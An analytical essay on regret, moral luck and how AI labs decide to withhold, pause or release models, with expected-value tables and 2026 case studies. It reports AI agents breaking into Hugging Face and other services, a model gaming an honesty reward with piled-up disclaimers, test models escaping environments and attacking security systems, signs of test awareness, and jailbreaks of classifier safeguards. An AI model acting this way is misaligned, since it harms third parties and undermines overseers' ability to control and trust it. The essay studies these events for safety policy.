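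Moral luck is the idea that how we judge people depends partly on things they could not control. Suppose two labs skip the same test on the same evidence. One model turns out harmless, and the other helps somebody poison a town's water. The two decisions were equally bad in expected value, but most people would judge the second lab more severely, and its managers would judge themselves more severely too. Thomas Nagel, replying to Williams, gave the example of a driver who has neglected his brakes, and who will have a death on his conscience only if a child happens to run into the road.

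Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, has described something close to agent-regret. After winning a Nobel Prize in 2024, he distinguished regret over doing something you knew was wrong from regret over something you would do again in the same circumstances but that may end badly. He said he felt the second kind.

Directors who vote for a release can feel agent-regret, because each of them helped bring it about. Sharing the decision need not weaken the feeling. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders writes that during his three years on OpenAI's alignment teams he sometimes imagined himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project. His nightmare was to watch the aftermath of Hiroshima "knowing that I had some small share of the responsibility". A director who voted against the release is a harder case. They did not choose the harm, but they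 are more than a bystander because they helped run the company that caused it.

The company itself can express regret only outwardly, by apologising, paying compensation and withdrawing the model. The law can also make it pay without proof of fault, which resembles the driver's special tie to the accident. Baron and Ritov noted that American law held drug companies liable for harm from well-made vaccines but not for harm from failing to make vaccines. But a company can do all this without anyone in it feeling troubled, and the directors who made the decision may have left by then. Agent-regret can restrain a release only if someone involved expects to see it as their own act. Saunders objected that OpenAI's first safety framework let the chief executive overrule the safety advisers, but this arrangement does leave at least one person who cannot attribute the decision to a committee.

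### Harms that are hard to regret

A lorry accident has one driver, one victim and one moment. Harm from AI often has none of these.

Strangers can misuse copies of released weights for years, so the harm has no single moment. Richardson and Gilovich say that regrets over actions fade partly because people do something about them, such as leaving the job they should not have taken. A lab cannot take back dangerous weights it has published, so its managers' regret might last longer than regret over actions usually does. But people also talk themselves out of regret when they cannot repair a mistake, and the managers might do so by pointing out, for example, that somebody else removed the safeguards. Saunders thinks that people should fear the costs of acting more than the costs of not acting when a failure is unrecoverable. That is sound for the failure itself, but a lab that pauses may be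 unable to recover a lost lead too, so the size of each loss still matters.

Diffuse harm has no identifiable victim. Suppose criminals use various models to commit 100,000 frauds a year, and 1,000 of those would not have happened without one lab's model. The lab is responsible for those 1,000 frauds, and its regret as a quantity includes all of them. But no victim can name the model, so the lab's managers will never learn of a particular person it harmed. They would probably feel much less regret than they would over a single traceable death.

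A third difficulty arises when a rival would have done the same harm anyway. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

The excuse that a rival would release the model anyway can be arithmetically correct. Suppose a harmful model will do 50 units of harm whichever lab releases it, and the lab that goes first gains 10. If the rival is certain to release it, the total is minus 40 when our lab goes first and minus 50 when it holds, not counting the rival's profit. Releasing has zero regret and holding has a regret of 10. Some evidence suggests that this reasoning affects people. In the vaccination study, reluctance to vaccinate fell sharply when participants learned that the children the vaccine would kill were the same ones who would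 have died of flu.

No lab can know that this condition holds. If the rival has a 60 per cent chance of releasing the model, our lab's release adds 20 in damage on average (40 per cent of 50), which is twice what it earns. The rival may also be hurrying because of our lab. If both labs use the excuse correctly, each can calculate that its own regret is zero, even though together they cause a loss of 50 that they could have avoided by agreeing to hold.

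The excuse can also stop applying. Saunders recalls that Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to look into an atomic bomb, later said he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Hinton's words suggest that the excuse doesn't remove agent-regret even while it applies, since he called it an excuse and still had something to console himself for.

### Extinction

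Managers who decide by asking which choice they would regret more afterwards will give no weight to the chance that AI kills everyone, by the following argument:

1. The weight of a bad outcome is its probability multiplied by the regret that the decision-makers would feel afterwards.
2. People can feel regret only while they are alive.
3. If AI kills everyone, the decision-makers die too.
4. Their regret afterwards would therefore be zero, and so is the weight of extinction, however probable it is.

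Suppose, for example, that releasing a model is worth 10 if all goes well but carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and that holding it back is worth zero. Suppose also that anyone who survives a disaster feels regret in proportion to its size.

| If the disaster happens | Loss | Expected regret as a quantity | Expected felt regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| It kills many people | 2,000 | Release 20, hold 9.9 | Release 20, hold 9.9 |
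| It kills everyone | 10,000 | Release 100, hold 9.9 | Release 0, hold 9.9 |

Managers who minimise the regret they would feel would hold back a model that might kill many people but release one that might kill everyone, because no one would be left to feel regret. Regret calculated by comparing outcomes avoids this flaw, since it doesn't depend on anyone surviving. The size of the loss entered for extinction depends on whether future generations count, but it would be the largest in the table either way.

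The second and third premises are hard to dispute. A slow catastrophe would give the managers some time for regret, but too little to matter here. If regret counted in proportion to time, and they lived for one month after realising their mistake instead of the 30 years they might live after an ordinary disaster, the 100 in the table would fall to about 0.3.

We should therefore reject the first premise, as the main versions of regret theory do. Bell, Loomes and Sugden add the feeling of regret to the value of the outcome, so the loss of 10,000 still counts when nobody is left to feel regret. The argument affects only people who judge an outcome solely by how much they imagine regretting it. That mistake is easy to make because "Which would I regret more?" sounds like a question about what matters.

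A defender of felt regret can reply that people already dread extinction, and that this dread can influence the decision just as well as later regret could. This is partly right, since parents buy life insurance out of concern for a future they will not see.

But dread is a poor substitute for anticipated regret. It may not grow with the probability of disaster or the number of deaths, and a manager can relieve it by thinking about something else, without reducing the danger. It also isn't tied to the manager's own choice, so someone who dreads that a rival will cause extinction may race to build the technology first. Even Saunders's nightmare about the bomb includes a survivor who watches in horror. When he discusses the fear that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and end all life, he proposes a limit on the odds instead of describing feelings, saying that one chance in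 a thousand was probably too high.

Experience cannot correct the error either, because nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. A lab that takes a small risk of extinction and survives will remember a successful launch, while one that holds back may remember a lost market. After ten such launches, the first lab's managers would be like the coach whose team keeps winning, with good reason to expect that they would regret a change.

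## Models withheld, rolled back and paused

Labs have sometimes held back a model because they feared the harm it might do, or stopped work after it had done some. OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model it thought people could use to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a small version at once, larger ones over the following months and the full model in November. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued publicly for this staged release, and Dario Amodei led the team that built the model, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Both later co-founded Anthropic.

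When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It did not call the delay a mistake, and it presented the staged release as a test case for developers of more powerful models. GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, or the delay may have given other people time to prepare. Managers who hold a model back seldom find out which explanation is right. The delay also cost OpenAI little money, since it had no product to sell at the time.

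In June 2023, Sam Altman told an audience in India that he lost the most sleep over the possibility that OpenAI had already done something really bad by launching ChatGPT. This was closer to a fear of future regret than to regret itself, because he knew of no such harm yet and did not say he would have decided differently. The worry came too late to influence the decision to launch.

### Two decisions at OpenAI in 2025

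On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged them even when they were angry or about to act rashly, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In an account published that May, the company explained that its automated tests had looked good and users in a trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have stopped the launch, so its managers had to weigh the good results against the expert testers' impressions. They decided to launch, and the company later wrote that this was the wrong decision.

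This statement comes closer to regret than anything Amodei has said about the first Claude. The managers considered a specific alternative, rejected it and later thought it would have been better. OpenAI also promised to block future launches over such impressions, even when the measurements looked good.

Less than three months later, Altman delayed OpenAI's open-weight model for extra tests, days before its planned release (Section 1). The tests held it up for a little under four weeks. Alongside the model, OpenAI published a study in which it had trained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Even those copies stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

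Even a manager who felt no regret would have tested the open-weight model for longer than the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI could withdraw the update but not the open weights.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It promised them up to $100 million in free use.

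Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the company's safety policy, and it rates the catastrophic risks that the policy covers as low. Before the managers let staff use an early version widely, they also held it for a 24-hour safety review, a step they had never taken.

Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, thought the risks were credible and called the extra time "a reasonable trade-off". But Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into the model on the day of the announcement.

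Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview, which stayed restricted. When a Fable 5 user asks about hacking or most topics in biology and chemistry, separate AI systems called classifiers pass the question to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and that some of the redirected questions would be harmless. In more than 1,000 hours of a paid public search, outsiders found no "universal jailbreak", meaning a trick that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

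The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus summed up the episode as "Scare, hype, release". In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he pointed out that some of the same people had been behind GPT-2 and that Anthropic's valuation had leapt after the warning. He added that the world had not ended, and that after two months the supposedly dangerous model was on sale with "some guardrails". Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, however, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in the guardrails. Nolan notes that Anthropic had filed to go public just over a week earlier.

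Marcus has the dates right, but a sincerely worried lab would also have warned people, built safeguards and then released. The lack of a disaster is weak support for his case, because a successful delay would also end without one. His case is stronger on publicity, since Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022 without telling the public but announced Mythos publicly. But it could hardly have secretly recruited dozens of companies to repair their software. Later events suggest that the danger was real. In a test that the UK institute reported in August, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while running without its safeguards against hacking.

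On 12 June, three days after the general release, the American government barred foreign nationals from using both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify some software flaws. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also raises more false alarms. Anthropic did not choose this interruption, so it provides no evidence about regret among the company's managers.

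### OpenAI's pause and the release of Astra

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and several other services. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

A second alarm came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical capability threshold in its policy. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI stopped all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

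On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused development over safety.

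OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but Altman's remark and the order of events suggest that the breach mattered a good deal. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused the training after the incident so it could make its systems more secure.

OpenAI has not published how much the pause cost. It mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it monitors. Experts told Fortune that investigating the breach probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing, but that figure excludes the cost of halting training. But in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, said that more researchers would have left the company without a pause.

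Astra went on release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. New tests had not cleared it. They had removed the remaining doubt that it was dangerous, because experts had seen it turn unknown flaws into working attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) therefore placed it at the Critical level, the first model to reach it. The evidence that had improved concerned the safeguards and Astra's own behaviour:

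| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden hacking requests disguised to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task | 56% of tests | None |

OpenAI had also moved its largest training run to a more secure setting and restarted it on 28 August. It released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

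Better safeguards can justify releasing a more dangerous model, but only if they improve faster than the danger grows. In the refusal test, the share of requests that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, or to about a fifth. If each successful request to Astra could do more than five times as much harm as one to the earlier model, the total risk from such requests would have risen. OpenAI has other layers of protection that this calculation leaves out, and the published figures do not show whether the overall risk rose or fell.

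The second test has a different weakness because OpenAI designed it after the Hugging Face breach and based it on the same kind of task. It mainly shows that Astra is unlikely to repeat that failure, which may be the one OpenAI's managers dreaded most. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The company told readers to consider the remaining failures and the signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

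### Anthropic's pauses

Four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said that it did not need one as long as it followed its own safeguards. In a post dated 31 August, it disclosed that it had also stopped some work. On 30 July it had reported three incidents in which its models gained access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company suspended external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own hacking tests. It also halted the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk tasks still awaited human review.

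The post also described two interruptions from before the summer. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and piling up disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. In April, they froze all changes to the training tasks for about a month because faulty tasks were arriving faster than anyone could check them. More than 10 per cent of the tasks had problems. That spring the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing most new features.

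Anthropic then tried to find out what it had avoided, which most labs never do after a cautious decision. Its researchers trained a model on 80 of the faulty tasks. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The company's released models did nothing as severe in simulations of the security incidents. The experiment provides some of the feedback that is missing when harm never happens, but it probably overstates what ordinary carelessness would have produced, because the researchers packed the faulty tasks together.

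Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at about the same time as the pause in training. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the model had probably finished training well before then, and the pause seemed smaller than OpenAI's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called both labs' pauses "a good first step" but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions" (quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A commentator known as Roon, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, also welcomed the pauses and advised, "Next time let's do it proactively".

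### Short delays, mostly after trouble

Laid side by side, the interruptions that the labs chose for themselves are all brief by the standards of most industries.

| Interruption | What prompted it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full release (2019) | Feared misuse | 9 months |
| OpenAI's open-weight model (2025) | Feared misuse of weights it could not recall | Under 4 weeks |
| Mythos, until the guarded release (2026) | The model's skill at hacking | 9 weeks |
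| Anthropic's training tasks, April 2026 | Faults found inside the company | About a month |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face breach | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Its own security incidents | Several weeks |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No incident, according to Amodei | At least 6 weeks |

The two halts in the summer of 2026, which drew the most attention, both followed incidents. Labs have also acted on a warning sign or a forecast, but nearly all of the other cases ended in a release or a return to work within about two months. An exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI scrapped in September because of its poor results on honesty.

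A short pause can be long enough, because a lab that stops to build a particular safeguard should start again when the safeguard works. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued similarly when OpenAI announced its halt that pacing means allowing "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that takes. But each lab judged for itself when it had done enough, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a lab to check its own models.

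The labs also paused without fully knowing what their rivals were doing. Anthropic halted its riskier training for part of the summer but revealed this only at the end of August, so OpenAI's managers may have believed their main rival was working at full speed. In the regret game of Section 3, a secret pause would give the other lab no reason to wait.

### From pausing alone to pacing together

On 4 June 2026, before either of the summer halts, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. It warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. Anthropic said it would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same.

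Tech Trenches calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival will always refuse. According to the article, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone in February, reached a valuation of $965 billion in late May, filed to go public and issued the warning three days after that. The objection is partly fair, since a single refusal would release everybody. But the condition also addresses regret at being beaten, because a lab that stops only when its rivals stop cannot lose its place to them. The pledge's value therefore depends on whether anyone builds a way to verify it, and a company that wanted an excuse could make the same offer and leave that work to others.

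After the Hugging Face breach, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to help with an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures when The Next Web published *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total soon passed 1,200. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki signed, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

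The signatories said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI who signed, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that the fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. In Zhao's account, anticipated regret at being beaten outweighs anticipated regret at causing harm. But the signatories asked for the means to slow down, and the letter did not commit anyone to using them. The pauses that summer also suggest that the letter's claim about competition was too strong, at least for pauses of a few weeks. In *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Axios wrote of both companies that "neither is stopping".

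Amodei set out a plan in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for a change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The plan has three steps:

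- Each lab admits outside evaluators, who get the same kind of access as employees and report on whether it keeps its promises.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. This promise is more useful than the one in June because it is unconditional and would let other labs see whether Anthropic was really waiting.

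In the same essay, Amodei wrote that the pause requested in the 2023 open letter "made little sense back then". He doubted that anyone could have used the time well, because the models of 2023 could not deceive or carry out attacks to any serious extent. Studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in instructive ways, and Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

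This argument makes sense for research, because people can learn more during a delay from a capable model than from a weak one. It is weaker for everything else that takes time. Governments could have spent a pause in 2023 setting up inspections or negotiating with China, neither of which required a dangerous model to study. Amodei himself lists public debate among the benefits of slowing down now. His view is also in slight tension with his pride in having held back Claude in 2022, which he credits with gaining the world a few months. The two positions are compatible if he thinks delaying a race among companies was worth more than delaying research, but he would then need some use for those months other than studying models.

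By November, Amodei was proposing a law that would require outside evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, slow frontier development generally, and set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a halt, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large, but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In the same essay, he announced a delay to Anthropic's next model. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, the delay was mainly meant to give the company time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

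Hours later, on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before each increase. The limits could rise as people gained confidence in the safety methods and as human abilities grew. Altman had already joined Pachocki in calling for an international body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

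Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future (quoted by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Taken literally, the statement ranks losing control as a worse regret than missing the greatest prize in the industry. But it compares two certain outcomes, and no lab will ever face that choice. Managers will have to decide whether to build a system that might escape control, and those who put the chance at one in a million could endorse the statement and carry on as before.

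## How regret moves the level of risk a lab accepts

Ranking a loss of control below a missed prize leaves open how large a chance of disaster a lab should accept. That depends on two amounts. Let B be what the lab gains by releasing now instead of holding, if the model is safe. Let L be what it loses by releasing instead of holding, if the model is not safe. If p is the probability of serious harm, releasing has the higher expected value when

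(1 − p) × B > p × L

which rearranges to

p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the release threshold. With B = 10 and L = 90 it is 10 per cent. (The first example in Section 1 had B = 7 and L = 103, hence its threshold of a little over 6 per cent.)

B and L are also the two regrets as quantities. Managers who hold a safe model have a regret of B, and managers who release a harmful one have a regret of L. Counting either regret twice moves the threshold:

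| How the managers count | Calculation | Release threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each regret once | 10 / (10 + 90) | 10% |
| Regret at being beaten twice | 20 / (20 + 90) | 18.2% |
| Regret at causing harm twice | 10 / (10 + 180) | 5.3% |

If the real risk is 15 per cent, releasing leaves the lab 5 worse off on average than holding, but managers who dread being beaten release anyway. If the risk is 7 per cent, releasing leaves the lab 3 better off, but managers who dread causing harm still hold. Managers who gave both regrets double weight would return to the 10 per cent threshold, because only the ratio of the two weights matters.

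For rarer and larger disasters, the shift is smaller in percentage points but about the same in proportion. If L were 9,990, the threshold would be 0.1 per cent, and doubling the weight on being beaten would raise it to almost 0.2 per cent.

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, states no acceptable probability of catastrophe. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk managers in other fields choose their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before they analyse any particular danger. If a lab has no stated acceptable probability, regret can still influence where it places its warning lines and how much evidence it demands.

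### False alarms and missed dangers

A capability threshold can fail in two ways. The lab may hold back a safe model, which is a false alarm, or release a harmful model that stayed under the threshold, which is a missed danger. Moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common.

Suppose a lab scores its models from 0 to 100 on a test of dangerous ability and holds back any model that scores above a set threshold. One model in five is dangerous. A false alarm counts as a loss of 10 and a missed danger as a loss of 90. The error rates below are invented.

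| Line | Safe models held | Dangerous models missed | Average cost | With regret at being beaten doubled | With regret at causing harm doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 2% | 3.56 | 6.76 | **3.92** |
| 60 | 15% | 10% | **3.00** | 4.20 | 4.80 |
| 80 | 5% | 18% | 3.64 | **4.04** | 6.88 |

Setting the line at a test score of 60 gives the lowest average loss. Managers who give double weight to regret at being beaten prefer 80, and those who give double weight to regret at causing harm prefer 40. People outside the lab can see this choice as purely technical, because it concerns a test score and may come months before any release.

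Real capability thresholds are harder to assess than a test score. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A lab meets it if its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if it sees or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improved threefold in a normal year, the combined gain would be ninefold, and a doubled rate would mean a gain of about 81-fold in a year.

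In August 2026, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked the claim using confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed that threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

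On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Eight days earlier, it had admitted that it once failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Zinner explains that forecasts matter here because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time a benchmark reveals it. Acting on forecasts is like moving the line from 60 to 40, since the lab will miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. Outsiders will find Anthropic's forecast harder to check, though, because the company did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

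### How strong a safety case must be

The same weights determine how convincing a safety case has to be. Suppose managers initially believe there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. With B = 10 and L = 90, they should release it only if the safety case brings those odds below 1 to 9. To do that, a favourable safety case must be more than 2.25 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one.

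If the managers give double weight to regret at causing harm, the required ratio rises to 4.5. If they instead give double weight to regret at being beaten, it falls to 1.125, and the safety case becomes little more than a formality, because a dangerous model could pass almost as easily as a safe one.

When the evidence is mixed, a lab that must prove its model safe will hold it, while a lab that may release until somebody proves danger will go ahead. In October 2024, Anthropic took on the burden of proving safety by requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from its capability thresholds, but it often could not make that case. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a post on its policy that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not establish that the risk was high. A longer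 trial in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available before they ended.

Because of this doubt, Anthropic chose cautious safeguards for itself. It could not use the same evidence to persuade governments or other companies to act, because they wanted proof of danger first. Anthropic therefore bore the burden of caution alone.

Regret can also affect how managers interpret the wording of a safety case. The argument about misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on graded claims. It describes severe misalignment that tests have not found as "very unlikely", and some of the harm it might cause as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A manager who takes "very unlikely" to mean 2 per cent would release the model under any of the three thresholds above, while one who takes it to mean 8 per cent would hold it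 back under the strictest. Managers who fear being beaten by a rival have a reason to prefer the lower figure.

Outside reviewers could correct for this if they were free to publish what they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic gave METR extensive access but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, and METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But competition then limits how well the public can check a safety argument, as well as how long the lab spends on it.

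Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that managers under time pressure may approve safety cases they do not understand, especially if AI wrote the cases. They propose that the decision-maker write a short argument that they understand the safety case, including a list of what they have not grasped and whether it matters. Other people can then test that understanding by asking the decision-maker to explain, predict and revise. The method also treats "felt unease" as a prompt to look for flaws in the safety case. This is a good use for anticipated regret, because a manager who dreads a release looks for the missing evidence instead of counting the dread itself as a reason against release. The team tried the method on an invented robotics company but has not yet tested whether examining real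 managers this way gives useful results.

### A precedent from medicine

Drug regulators face the same two errors, and researchers have calculated how strict the approval standard should be. A conventional clinical trial gives an ineffective drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked whether that figure minimises the expected harm to patients. For 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States, they used data on the death and disability each disease causes to estimate the harm of approving a useless drug and of rejecting a useful one.

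For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the best figure was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. The usual figure was therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. By analogy, a lab should not apply the same standard of proof to a model that might write insulting emails and one that might help build a weapon.

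The precedent also shows how feedback can distort a bar. A regulator that approves a harmful drug will hear from the victims, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if it had approved a drug it rejected. That gives regulators a reason to be too strict. AI managers may have the opposite incentive, to be too lenient, because a rival's success is in the news while the harm from a model may be diffuse or hard to trace. Unlike regulators, they also work for the company that earns B.

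This calculation would be much harder for AI. Isakov and colleagues had national statistics on each disease, while a lab would have to guess the size of a catastrophe that has never happened. Patients in a trial also accept the risk for themselves, whereas a failed release can injure people who never used the model. Even so, a lab that published its estimates of B and L would let others see whether its threshold changed because of new facts or because it weighed the same facts differently.

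### Safeguards adopted on suspicion

Managers can sometimes add a safeguard instead of choosing between releasing a model and holding it. If the safeguard causes only a small loss, they should add it even when they can say little more than that the model might be dangerous. Suppose a safeguard causes a loss of 1 whether or not the model is dangerous, and cuts the loss from a dangerous model from 90 to 10. It prevents a loss of 80 if the model is dangerous, so it is worth adding whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 80, or 1.25 per cent.

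Anthropic acted on this reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections (AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3). These include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger security for the weights. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed these protections, but had not established that it did. It later described the cost to its business as reasonable. Expected value can justify the decision without any extra weight on regret at causing harm.

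Anthropic did something similar in February 2026 with the risk that a model might sabotage its own developers. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant capability threshold, but admitted on its policy page that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published the kind of risk report that crossing the threshold would have called for.

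OpenAI took a more expensive precaution on 7 August 2026, when it restricted work on Astra on the suspicion that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI told Axios that its policy required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to say that Astra met the threshold.

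This case is unusual because tests confirmed the suspicion within 25 days. OpenAI's staff would have spent those days working on a Critical model under looser security if the company had waited for proof. If the tests had cleared Astra, the restrictions would have slowed work for a few weeks unnecessarily. The doubt about Claude Opus 4 was never resolved as clearly, so Anthropic's managers cannot know whether their precaution prevented anything.

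Acting on suspicion becomes harder to defend as safeguards become more expensive. If the safeguard in the example cost 20 instead of 1, it would be worth adding only when the probability of danger exceeded 25 per cent. If nobody knows how to build the safeguard, the lab can comply with a rule requiring it only by holding the model and giving up B. According to a study by the research institute RAND that Anthropic cites, security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The same rule can therefore begin as an inexpensive precaution and later require an indefinite pause.

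### When a rival releases without safeguards

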